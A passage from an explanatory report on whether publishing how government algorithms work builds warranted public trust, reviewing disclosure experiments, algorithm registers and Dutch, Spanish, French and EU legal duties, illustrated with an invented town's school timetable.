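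The published order has not always decided who gets a kidney. The regional organisations that collect organs may skip the list if an organ might otherwise go to waste. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations skipped the list for 2% of kidneys in 2020 and 18% in 2023. Their reasons for doing so were much less public than the list. After federal officials began scrutinising the practice, the rate across all organs fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

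Doctors can also respond to a published rule by changing a patient's treatment. In 2018, new rules for allocating donor hearts gave higher priority to patients with one kind of heart pump. The share of transplant patients who had used that pump while waiting then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The pump carries medical risks. Some of these patients may have needed it, but Anagnostides and colleagues see strong signs of gaming. They recommend random audits and less reliance on facts that a hospital can alter.

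Neither problem is a good reason to hide the weights, but a patient who trusted the kidney list in 2023 because she had read the rules would have trusted it too much. To judge the list, she also needed to know how often officials departed from it.

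## What do experiments find about disclosure and trust?

Unlike case studies such as Boston's, controlled experiments can show whether disclosure changes trust. Researchers randomly choose who sees an explanation, then ask everyone the same questions. But like surveys of trust, these experiments would often count a patient who trusted the kidney list too much as a success.

Most experiments on public decisions use vignettes, short invented cases that participants read and judge. Typical cases involve refused visas, suspected fraud and police advice. The cases closest to optimisation involve a refused daycare place or a group vote.

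### Access to the algorithm or a reason for the result

Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compares a government offering access to its algorithm with one explaining why the algorithm produced a particular result. It uses two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Officials have little discretion in the visa case, which is a single refusal, and more in the fraud case, where a suspicion is closer to a prediction than to a final decision.

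Explanation raised the perceived trustworthiness of the decision more than access did, and some of the gain extended to the human official involved. But the effects were inconsistent across the two scenarios. *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the test in China and confirmed that explanation raises trust, but found that access also matters and that both have more effect when officials have more discretion. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

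For the invented town, this suggests that telling a mother "your school's buses serve another school first" would increase her trust more than giving her a link to the source code. That isn't a good reason to keep the code secret, because access helps most people indirectly, when a journalist or an auditor finds an error and the council corrects it. People who only read a vignette and fill in a questionnaire can't experience this benefit.

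### Empty reasons and specific reasons

The Dutch police have an online tool for people who think a web shop or seller has cheated them. It assesses the case and sometimes advises the person not to file a report. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments with a mock version that gave everyone the same advice. In the first experiment, with 717 people, the researchers varied whether participants also learned how the tool worked, why it had given this advice, or both. Any explanation greatly increased trust, and it made little difference which one people saw. In the second, with 1,005 people, telling them what they could do instead had a limited further effect.

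The published version, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), adds that explanations made people more likely to follow the advice. It suggests that people may trust the tool more because they see the government making an effort to explain, whatever the explanation says.

Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, an early account of the project, reported that a specific reason had a substantial effect and a description of the procedure only a small one. If that is right, people respond to the content of an explanation, which is less worrying than the later result. The later publication covers both experiments and deserves more weight, but the two accounts disagree, so it is worth looking for a test that uses an explanation with no content at all.

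In an experiment reported in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to judge three official letters. One refused a child a daycare place, another refused a refugee a transfer to a centre near his sister, and the third refused a student a place on a master's course. Each letter concerned one person, but came from an authority that has to allocate people or places. Each participant saw letters signed by an official or letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

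Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to the average of the two ratings, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason given | What the daycare letter said | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The office applied the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
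| What would have changed the result | Centres further away might have had a place | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Specific cause | The chosen centres had no place free | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The mother learns nothing from the empty reason, since any lawful office applies the regulations. It still produced about a quarter of the gain that a specific cause did when a computer decided, and nearly half when an official did. In the university scenario, it even did better than the general rule (0.51 points against 0.17, averaged over both kinds of decision-maker). But specific reasons did much better than empty ones overall, so content clearly also matters.

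Specific reasons also closed most of the fairness gap between automated decisions and an official's. Participants rated automated decisions 0.58 points less fair when no reason was given, but only about 0.2 points less fair when the reason was specific. The two kinds of specific reason worked about equally well overall, but giving the specific cause worked better for daycare (1.46 points against 1.06), perhaps because telling a mother that she could have applied further from home sounded like blaming her.

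None of these experiments quite matches the case of the girl at Hill School, whose late finish depends on other children. The daycare letters said that the centres were full but did not explain which families had got the places or why. An honest letter about Hill would have to mention that Park would finish late if Hill did not. Some parents might find that fairer than "no place is available", but others might start to resent Park.

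### Disclosing bad news

In the experiments described so far, disclosure raised trust or left it unchanged. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that trust can also fall sharply. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Each of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. These cases involve routine processing and risk prediction rather than optimisation.

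In some descriptions officials did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. A third type gave the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of three drawbacks: the government might come to depend on AI, people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or its workings might be too opaque to assess.

Average trust in government was 3.21 among people who read about officials and 3.71 among those who read only about AI's benefits. It was below 3.21 when the description included any of the drawbacks. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's sense of losing control was 4.14 among those who read about officials, about 4.5 among those who read only about AI's benefits, and about 5.4 among those who read about any drawback. Among people who read about dependence on AI, 81.6% were above the midpoint of that scale, compared with 45.4% of those who read about officials.

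Nobody in the experiment saw how an algorithm worked, so the result doesn't show that disclosing one backfires. People given the paragraph on opacity read that it was hard to see how AI made decisions, and the paragraph also raised a concern about privacy. The description of benefits raised trust by promising better service, much like the attractive leaflet about timetable B. The questions also covered government in general, including whether it always acts in citizens' best interests, which is the sort of generic attitude that O'Neill distrusts.

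Still, a council that publishes timetable C next to B also gives parents bad news. An older experiment, *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019), tested what happens when an agency discloses an awkward trade-off. It asked 1,546 Dutch adults about regulators of schools, healthcare and financial markets, each of which had to choose between punishing a rule-breaker and being lenient. A control group read only general information about the agency. Other groups learned what it had decided, and some also learned how or why.

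The researchers measured trust by asking whether people saw the agency as competent, well-meaning and honest. Disclosure raised trust in the schools and healthcare regulators, but not significantly in the financial one. Giving reasons had a clearer advantage over other kinds of disclosure only for the schools regulator. The same kind of disclosure can raise trust in one public body and not in another, even within a single experiment.

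The positive result for healthcare is interesting because de Fine Licht had argued that openness works less well when decisions involve life and death. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues summarise her earlier experiments as finding that openness could reduce legitimacy, especially on contested subjects. In one experiment, on new rules of conduct at a school, explaining the reasons made people more willing to accept the decision, but describing the deliberations did not. The healthcare result doesn't refute her argument, because it concerned leniency towards a rule-breaker, which is very different from putting a price on a life. We also can't infer from it how parents would react to learning that the council declined to pay $6,670 to spare a child a late finish.

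*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust or their support for a policy. Their existing trust in government and worries about privacy were better predictors of both. A council is therefore unlikely to gain much trust by announcing that it uses algorithms responsibly.

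### Everyone loses and trust rises

Henning and Langenbach's results count against an earlier prediction that disclosure raises trust only among people who get what they want, because every letter was a refusal. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction more directly by making all 181 of their American participants lose.

Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and each time learned that the decision had gone against them. Before seeing the result, 86 of them explored an interactive display of other people's views. The display arranged these people by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. The 86 had to look at three people with different positions, and could hear recordings of them describing their lives.

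Using the display raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and their feeling that they understood it by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to go along with the result, though the evidence for this was weaker. Their opinions of the proposals didn't change measurably, so the display seems to have made losing more acceptable without persuading people that they had been wrong.

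However, the researchers had selected the people on the display to fit the result they were going to announce. Participants saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage and then learned that their side had lost, so supporters were told it had failed and opponents were told it had passed. This made sense as a way to study losers on both sides, and the voices belonged to real people. But the participants' trust was unearned, because no group had actually made the collective decision they came to trust and felt they understood.

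The display also had less effect on people who had put more into the process. About half of the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, and their gain in trust was only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, parents who have spent months at consultation meetings may be harder to reassure than typical experiment participants.

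People may also trust a real procedure without understanding it. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a participatory budget that used a voting method called equal shares. In its basic form, this method divides the money equally among voters and funds a project if its supporters can cover the cost from their shares. One participant admitted to not fully understanding the algorithm but "had the feeling a lot of thought went into it". This is a comment rather than an experimental result, and the participant may have been right about the thought that went into it. Still, it shows that a council could learn little from a high trust rating about whether anyone had followed its explanation.

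### The illusion of understanding

People may not even need to read an explanation to feel that they understand. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation is available can produce this feeling. In their account, it works in three steps:

1. People believe that they could look up how the algorithm works.
2. This makes them feel empowered, and they mistake the feeling for understanding.
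3. They then rely on the algorithm's results more than they have reason to.

The effect depends on what the explanation is about and whether people expect it to help them use the algorithm better. The research was on consumers rather than residents, but a council could easily produce the same effect by accident. A link labelled "How we chose your school's start time" might reassure thousands of parents who never click on it, even if the page behind it were wrong or blank.

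But knowing that information is available doesn't always raise trust. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two experiments in which American adults read about their freedom-of-information rights or about open government data. This knowledge had either no relation or a slightly negative one to their trust in government agencies. Perhaps reading about a right to request documents reminds people that agencies have something to hide, while seeing a link to an explanation gives them the opposite impression. The two papers also measured different things, and a person can feel she understands a formula but still distrust the agency that uses it.

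Research discussed in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that people also overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers. Going back to a timetable drawn up by hand would therefore not correct this overconfidence. It might only make it easier for residents to imagine what an official had been thinking.

False confidence among residents would matter less if officials reliably caught the errors. Evidence from people who use algorithms at work is discouraging:

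- Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own judgement. Explanations had no effect on their trust.
- Selten and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.
- *Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020), an experiment on decision-making with algorithms, found that even experienced people failed to identify all the mistakes.

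These studies concern advice on individual cases, which officials can compare with their own experience. Officials have less to compare a timetable for a whole district with, because nobody can work out a better one by hand. An official might notice that a school finishes at an absurd hour, but probably not that the data understates every bus journey by five minutes.

### An experiment that could separate earned from unearned trust

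To test whether an explanation helps people judge decisions well, researchers need to show some participants a sound decision and others a faulty one. Useful disclosure should raise trust in the sound decision, lower trust in the faulty one, or both.

Suppose researchers turn the earlier example of the attractive leaflet into an experiment. They show all the parents timetable B, but the bus travel times used to make it are right for half of them and wrong for the other half. Parents in each half see the timetable alone, with the leaflet, or with the travel times and a way to compare them with real journeys. The table gives invented average trust ratings from 1 to 7.

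| What parents see | Sound timetable | Faulty timetable | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Leaflet | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Travel times | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

Judged by average trust, the leaflet is best and publishing the travel times is slightly worse than publishing nothing. But the leaflet raises trust just as much when the timetable is wrong. Only the travel times help parents tell the two apart. Write T for average trust. The earned part of the change is:

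(T for sound, disclosed − T for faulty, disclosed) − (T for sound, undisclosed − T for faulty, undisclosed)

This difference is 1.4 for the travel times and 0 for the leaflet. Most experiments on disclosure have no faulty version, so they can't calculate it. With groups of equal size, detecting a difference between two gaps also takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large difference between two averages. The police experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, were big enough for their own questions but might be too small to measure this difference.

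To be useful to a council, the experiment would also need a group that receives an explanation that looks helpful but contains no information, like the reference to applicable regulations. This would show how much people respond merely to the effort to explain. Another group should see a link without being made to open it. Researchers should test understanding with factual questions, such as how many children would be late under timetable C, because people's own reports of understanding are unreliable. To test the earlier predictions too, they should include both winners and losers and tell some people that the decision is still open.

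The disclosure must be able to reveal the fault. A parent can't find wrong travel times in a page that lists only the objective, so it would be unfair to blame her for trusting that page. If the fault is complicated, it may be better to test whether one journalist or auditor in a hundred finds it and whether everyone else then hears about it.

Some researchers have started to vary the quality of the AI system. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) varies both the accuracy of a system's output and the explanation that comes with it. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants judged 15 loan applications with each AI system, and one system was deliberately good. Average trust was 2.98 with no explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. Novices were the most influenced by whether there was any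 explanation, while experts' trust better matched the systems' quality.

A loan involves a prediction followed by a single decision, so this study, too, differs considerably from setting a timetable. The difference in trust is nearly two standard deviations, much larger than in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, and other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on it. If the contrast between novices and experts holds up, it is bad news for councils, because nearly every resident is a novice at optimisation.

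### What the averages show

The effect of openness seems smaller when many studies are considered together. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (Wang and Guan, 2023), a meta-analysis that statistically combines 436 estimates from 49 studies, found that government transparency has an average positive effect on trust of 0.13. If this figure is a correlation, as is common in such reviews, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's trust (0.13² ≈ 0.017).

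The effect was weaker for transparency about decision-making and for transparency that people encounter through a computer, and a web page explaining how a council chose its timetable involves both. Wang and Guan also found that the effect doesn't rise steadily with the amount of transparency, which fits the idea that people can have too much information as well as too little.

Their average covers very different kinds of openness and research. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed the same subject and found that results vary with the research design. Observational studies, which compare people or places without controlling what anyone sees, often find more trust where there is more transparency. Openness may create trust, but governments that already deserve trust may also be more willing to publish.

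Research on AI explanations is a little more encouraging. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much its users trust it. The studies cover users of all kinds of AI, many of whom chose to use it, whereas parents can't choose a different council's timetable. The correlation also has the weakness discussed above, since it would be just as strong if explanations made people trust bad systems.

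In an experiment reported in *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) asked nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy to judge six systems in areas including health, public services and online commerce. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people slightly more willing to let the system decide, mainly because they felt more favourable towards it. Changes in their beliefs about the system played a much smaller part. People still worried about privacy after reading the explanation.

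That result weakens the case that explanations build trust by informing people. If the explanations had worked mainly by correcting mistakes, people's beliefs should have changed more than their attitudes. Instead, attitudes improved while beliefs changed little. This looks more like the effect of the police tool's explanations, where the effort to explain seemed to matter more than the content.

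### Invented refusals and real losses

In vignette experiments, researchers make participants pay attention. Wuttke and colleagues disabled the "continue" button for 30 seconds on each page, and around 99% of participants could later say which subject they had read about. Outside experiments, few people notice public algorithms. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) reports a 2021 survey of 1,566 residents of the county around Pittsburgh. Only 8% said they knew of any algorithm that the local governments used in making decisions, although several were in use.

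More people recognised particular algorithms when shown a list, and 52% had heard of the smart traffic lights. About 71% approved of using algorithms in transport, compared with 37% in criminal justice and 37% in social services. Experiments on bail, police advice and welfare fraud may therefore overstate how suspicious people would be of a bus timetable produced by an algorithm, at least before parents learn their children's new school start times.

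Vignettes are weakest at showing how people react when a decision goes against them personally. Participants in Henning and Langenbach's study read a letter to "Ms. L" about someone else's daughter, and didn't have to find childcare as a result. Personal circumstances may matter, but the results point in different directions. Parents rated the daycare refusals 0.15 points less fair than other people did, while people with experience of daycare admissions rated them 0.21 points fairer.

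The Dutch police tool shows how much real behaviour can differ from behaviour in an experiment. Before researchers rewrote its explanations, 72% of real users whom it advised not to file a report filed one anyway. Utrecht University contrasted this with 9.4% of participants in the experiment who had received a specific reason, and suggested that better explanations could lower the real figure. The explanation probably accounts for some of the difference, but real users believed someone had cheated them, whereas participants had lost nothing and could ignore the matter without consequence. The fair comparison is between participants who got a reason and those who didn't.

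San Francisco's survey gives a rough idea of how much a real outcome can matter. The gap in satisfaction between families who got their first choice of start time and those who got their third was 56% of the scale. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, the best explanation raised perceived fairness by 20% of the scale. Satisfaction depends more on the outcome than perceived fairness does, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but it would be surprising if a good explanation made up for a start time that a family can't manage.

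Experiments can ask participants to judge real decisions about themselves. WARC, a marketing-information service, describes a 2016 study by René Kizilcec in which 103 students on an online course submitted essays for other students to mark. An algorithm then adjusted the grades for bias in the marking. Some students learned only their grade, and others received more explanation. Henning and Langenbach cite the study as evidence that explanations reduce trust if they are too many, too long or too complicated. The study was small, and a grade on an online course matters less than a child's school day.

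A public body could run a similar trial at little cost. When the police rewrote the tool's explanations, they could have shown the new ones to a random half of users and compared how many people in each half filed a report. A council could likewise send half of its families a notice with only their new start time, and the other half a notice that also gave the specific reason. The council would also have to check which reasons were true to learn whether any extra trust was warranted.

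## What do algorithm registers and legal duties to disclose deliver?

In some countries, a council has to publish something about its algorithms whether or not that raises trust. Several governments keep an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms they use with a short description of each. Courts and legislators have also given people rights to particular information, such as the assumptions behind a permit or the source code of a program that checks claims for a discount. Legal texts, interviews and the registers themselves are good evidence of what public bodies have to disclose, but not of how residents react.

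### Three registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first public algorithm registers in 2019, according to *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), an article on the Dutch government website Digital Government. The Netherlands followed with a national register in December 2022. By April 2026, more than 500 public bodies had listed over 1,300 algorithms in the national register, and the interior ministry aimed to reach 1,600 that year.

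Digital Government's *Algorithms* defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer carries out. The town's timetable search would qualify, whether or not anyone called it AI. Nearly all other software would too, so public bodies must leave most of it out. On average, each has listed fewer than three algorithms. Some selection is sensible, since readers don't need an entry for a payroll spreadsheet, but they can't tell from the register what a body has omitted.

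Canada's federal register, which opened in November 2025, covers only AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 of its entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. A department that regards its scheduling program as ordinary software might not think to list it.

Britain's register relies on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools of all kinds. Central government departments must complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. Departments explain why they use the tool, what data it needs, how staff use its results and what could go wrong. Local councils do not have to use the standard, which is a large gap for optimisation because councils arrange school transport in England.

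### An entry for the timetable

The fields that Das and colleagues list for the Canadian register include none for an objective, a weight or a constraint. Using some of those fields, the invented town might describe its timetable search like this:

| Field | The town's entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Finds efficient start times for schools |
| Primary users | Council employees |
| Status | In production |
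| Capabilities | Optimisation |
| Data sources | Enrolment records, bus travel times |
| Results | Lower transport costs and fewer late finishes |

Even if everything in this entry is true, a mother who read it would not learn about the $12 million cap or the rejected timetables. The council could add them to the description, but the form wouldn't prompt it to.

Searching a register for the word "optimisation" may not help her much either. Das and colleagues describe several Canadian systems as optimising workflows, but the systems they cite turn scanned documents into structured data or detect duplicates. These systems save staff time, but they don't search for the best of many plans.

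### What Canada's entries omit

Das and colleagues read the entries for information on the algorithm, the office procedures around it, and the judgement staff still have to exercise. One researcher coded the entries, then refined the codes in discussion with the other three.

They found that 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. About a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, and many don't mention that it could be wrong. For example, Canada's border agency uses Fuzzy Search to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other in the register, but its entry gives almost no information about what officers do with a flag. The researchers also found no entry for Chinook, a tool for processing visa and permit applications, though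 it may be listed under another name.

These findings depend on how the researchers interpreted short descriptions, and they don't include a count of the entries that leave out training or uncertainty. Many entries are for tools that translate or summarise documents, where leaving out a paragraph on officers' discretion does little harm, but the same omission matters much more for a tool used at a border. For a school timetable, the equivalent would be leaving out who set the cap and whether officials changed the result by hand after the search.

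Canada also has a separate duty to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. The duty may not apply to all 303 tools, but the figure suggests that a disclosure rule doesn't guarantee much disclosure.

### Who uses a register

Few parents will ever look up their council in a national register, so its value depends largely on journalists, campaigners and auditors using it. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) draws on 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people in the Netherlands, some from public bodies that fill in registers and others from oversight authorities and watchdog groups that are likely to use them.

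Nieuwenhuizen found that public bodies disclose selectively and that neither the authorities nor the watchdogs currently find registers useful. Ordinary residents are therefore unlikely to benefit from registers indirectly, through these most expert readers.

But registers may make the bodies that fill them in more careful about their algorithms. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's team for digital rights and ethics, told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organisation to stay critical of it. For example, an official who has to describe the timetable search for publication might notice that nobody has written down why the cap is $12 million. Interviews can't show that public bodies run better algorithms as a result, though it is plausible. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers are, for now, "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisations rather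 than a meaningful tool for transparency. The interior ministry has asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organisations complete their entries.

There is even less evidence on whether registers raise trust. Kalshoven believes that secrecy breeds distrust and openness fosters trust, but offers no measurements. Das and colleagues predict that selective registers may keep trust stable on the surface while eroding it over time, but nobody has measured this either.

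De Meijer's (2023) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *From explainability to trust*, explored positive and negative effects of registers on trust in government decisions. It used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between described options that differ in several features at once, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. This method can help a government decide what to put in a register, but it can't show what a register does for residents who don't know it exists. Judging by the survey around Pittsburgh, those residents may be the great majority.

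### The nitrogen model and the choices behind it

A Dutch court has required much more than a register entry. Farms and roads give off nitrogen compounds that settle on protected nature areas and damage them. In 2015 the Netherlands began a programme that let new projects use up part of an expected fall in nitrogen. Applicants had to use software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen their project would add.

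In the Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the country's highest administrative court considered permits for six farms. The programme's rules depended on how many moles of nitrogen a project would deposit on each hectare in a year:

| Deposit | What the project needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | No permission |
| 0.05 to 1 | No permission, though some projects had to notify the authorities |
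| Above 1 | A permit, available if nitrogen did not rise or if the authority gave the project a share of the available room |

AERIUS calculates a figure, and fixed rules determine what follows, so it doesn't search for the best plan. But the court's standard for such programs could also apply to optimisation. According to Benhadi's summary in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (2019), a public body must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision fully, in good time, in a suitable form and without waiting for a request. The standard also covers partly automated decisions, and it applies whether or not the software is AI. Still, the case was about permits for individual farms, so a court might not extend the standard to a timetable for a whole town.

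The duty to publish choices matters most for optimisation. The Dutch government, for instance, had decided that half of the nitrogen reduction from its own measures could go to new economic activity. That is a judgement about how to weigh nature against growth, like the town's judgement about money and children's afternoons. RIVM, the public institute that manages AERIUS, found that the program works correctly, including how it models the nitrogen reaching nature areas, but no such check could show that half was the right share.

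The thresholds were also choices. The programme let projects deposit up to 1 mole of nitrogen without a permit, although under the court's case law even an extra 0.02 moles could have significant effects on an area that already had too much.

The court also came close to requiring reasons for the choices as well as disclosure of them. In a follow-up ruling, *Uitspraak 201600617* (2018), the Raad van State recalled that it had asked for better support for some of the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme.

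If the same standard applied to the town, the council would have to publish the $12 million cap, the 4 p.m. cut-off and the bus travel times before anyone asked. It probably wouldn't have to publish timetable C, which the search produced and the council rejected.

### The code behind an electricity discount

Spain's best-known case concerned the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity suppliers use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount as a vulnerable consumer. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, asked for information about the program in 2018. In 2019 an official transparency council granted access to the technical specification, the test results and any other documents showing how BOSCO works, but not to the source code. Two courts upheld the refusal.

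The history appears in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that finally decided the case. The lower courts had accepted three main arguments for secrecy:

- **Intellectual property:** the state owns its software and can protect it as a company would.
- **Security:** an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown flaw and reach databases that record people's incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence.
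- **No need:** BOSCO is only a tool, and anyone refused the discount can still ask a court whether the refusal was lawful.

Civio also asked for just the part of the code that makes the decision, to check whether the program applied the legal conditions. In September 2025 the Supreme Court weighed the competing interests and ruled that the government should provide the source code. Civio (2025) reports that the judges refused to treat security or intellectual property as absolute limits on a constitutional right to public information.

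The ruling was probably right to give little weight to the last argument. A judge can overturn a mistaken refusal without reading any code, but applicants who don't suspect a programming error have little reason to go to court.

The case rests on Spain's general law on access to public information, so its reasoning isn't limited to AI and could extend to an optimisation program. Access to the code would be less useful there, however. BOSCO checks fixed conditions, so an outsider can read the code to see whether it applies each legal condition correctly. The town's result depends on the cap, which might be stored in a separate settings file. A council could therefore release thousands of lines of code, most of them from a solver that any town can buy, without revealing the cap. The objective and the constraints would be easier to find in the specification, which Civio had obtained for BOSCO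 without going to court.

Disclosing code also does not replace giving reasons for a decision. The outline of a talk by Quintana (2026), the judge who wrote the ruling, lists giving reasons as a substantive requirement for automated administrative decisions.

### France's duty to explain weights

French law comes closest to asking for what a reader of an optimised decision needs. Under France's Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration, all but the smallest public bodies must publish the rules behind their main algorithms if these contribute to decisions about individuals. The decision itself must mention that an algorithm played a part. The person concerned can then ask the body to explain:

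- how, and how far, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- what data it used and where they came from
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to her case
- what operations it carried out

The duty applies to partly automated decisions and to any algorithm, so it covers ordinary optimisation. The same legal code also lets people request source code, with exceptions for matters such as public security.

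However, the restriction to individual decisions is serious. Parents could ask for the weights if a search assigned their daughter to a school, but if it set the start times of every school in town, the council could argue that this was a general decision and that the rule did not require it to disclose anything to them.

Disclosing weights "as applied to her case" also works better for a points system than for an optimisation search. A lung patient can add up her own points, but Hill School's late finish depends partly on Park School's enrolment. An official who listed only the facts about Hill would mislead people, even if every fact were correct.

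In 2018 the French Constitutional Council also ruled that officials may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. This ban does not cover an ordinary optimisation program, because people fix its objective and constraints before it runs.

### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a person can claim one if:

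1. a public body or company made a decision about her on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system in one of the areas the Act lists;
2. the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way; and
3. she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if the system did not make the decision alone. The Act's list includes systems that assign people to schools or determine eligibility for essential public benefits, but not systems that set school start times.

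Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. That summer, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas. It did not postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) likewise shows the general start date as unchanged. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so until December 2027 a public body might argue that no system yet meets the first condition.

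The amended Act generally exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, but gives those intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. On the reading least favourable to residents, they might have to wait until August 2030 for an explanation. Article 86 doesn't mention such a delay, so courts may well read it more generously.

A resident would also have to show that the program was AI, and it is unclear whether ordinary optimisation qualifies. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count as AI, but exclude systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. One example is a satellite network that uses machine learning to help allocate bandwidth. The guidelines also exclude classical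 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good solution quickly.

The Commission excludes some optimisation systems because, it says, they don't go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a possible sign of this. A town could therefore owe less explanation for an old method than for a new one, even if both produced the same timetable. Boston's search, which used a shortcut to estimate bus costs, could plausibly be either excluded or covered.

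Critics soon objected to the exclusion. Conventus Law's *EU*, a legal commentary, calls it odd because many AI tools do little except solve optimisation problems. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that the Commission contradicts the Act's own preamble, under which any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing. The 2026 amendment gives the critics some support. It includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation" as a category in a list for the organisations that assess high-risk AI. The list doesn't define AI, but the category would make little sense if optimisation never counted as AI.

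### Which disclosures each duty reaches

The table compares these duties with the disclosures listed at the start. Several entries are inferences, because none of the court cases was about an optimised decision.

| | Registers | Dutch ruling | Spanish ruling | French code | EU Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers ordinary optimisation?** | Dutch and British: yes; Canadian: unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes, for decisions about individuals | Unclear |
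| The use of an algorithm | Yes | Yes | Not at issue | Yes | Yes |
| The objective and weights | If volunteered | Yes, as choices | If written in the code | Yes | Perhaps, as main elements |
| The constraints | If volunteered | Yes, as choices | If written in the code | Probably | Perhaps, as main elements |
| The data | Usually only the sources | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The code | No | No | Yes | Yes, on request | No |
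| The rejected alternatives | No | Probably not | No | No | No |
| The reason for one person's outcome | No | Not directly | No | Partly | Yes |
| A trade-off tool | No | No | No | No | No |

The Dutch standard suits a timetable best, because it covers the cap and the data, and residents don't have to request the information. French law is better for a parent who wants to know how a search algorithm was used to assign her child's school. Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles her to an explanation, but a council could probably comply without giving her any figures to check.

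None of these duties clearly covers rejected alternatives. A resident could file a freedom-of-information request for timetables A and C, but it would succeed only if somebody had saved them, and an analyst who ran the search once with a $12 million cap might never have seen C. Legislators could close this gap by requiring councils to run the search with a few different caps and publish every result before they vote, which would take little extra work.

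## Does disclosure help residents contest a decision, and which residents?

Suppose the mother of the girl at Hill School suspects that the town's bus travel times are wrong, and that her daughter needn't finish at 4:15. To get the timetable changed, she has to get through five steps:

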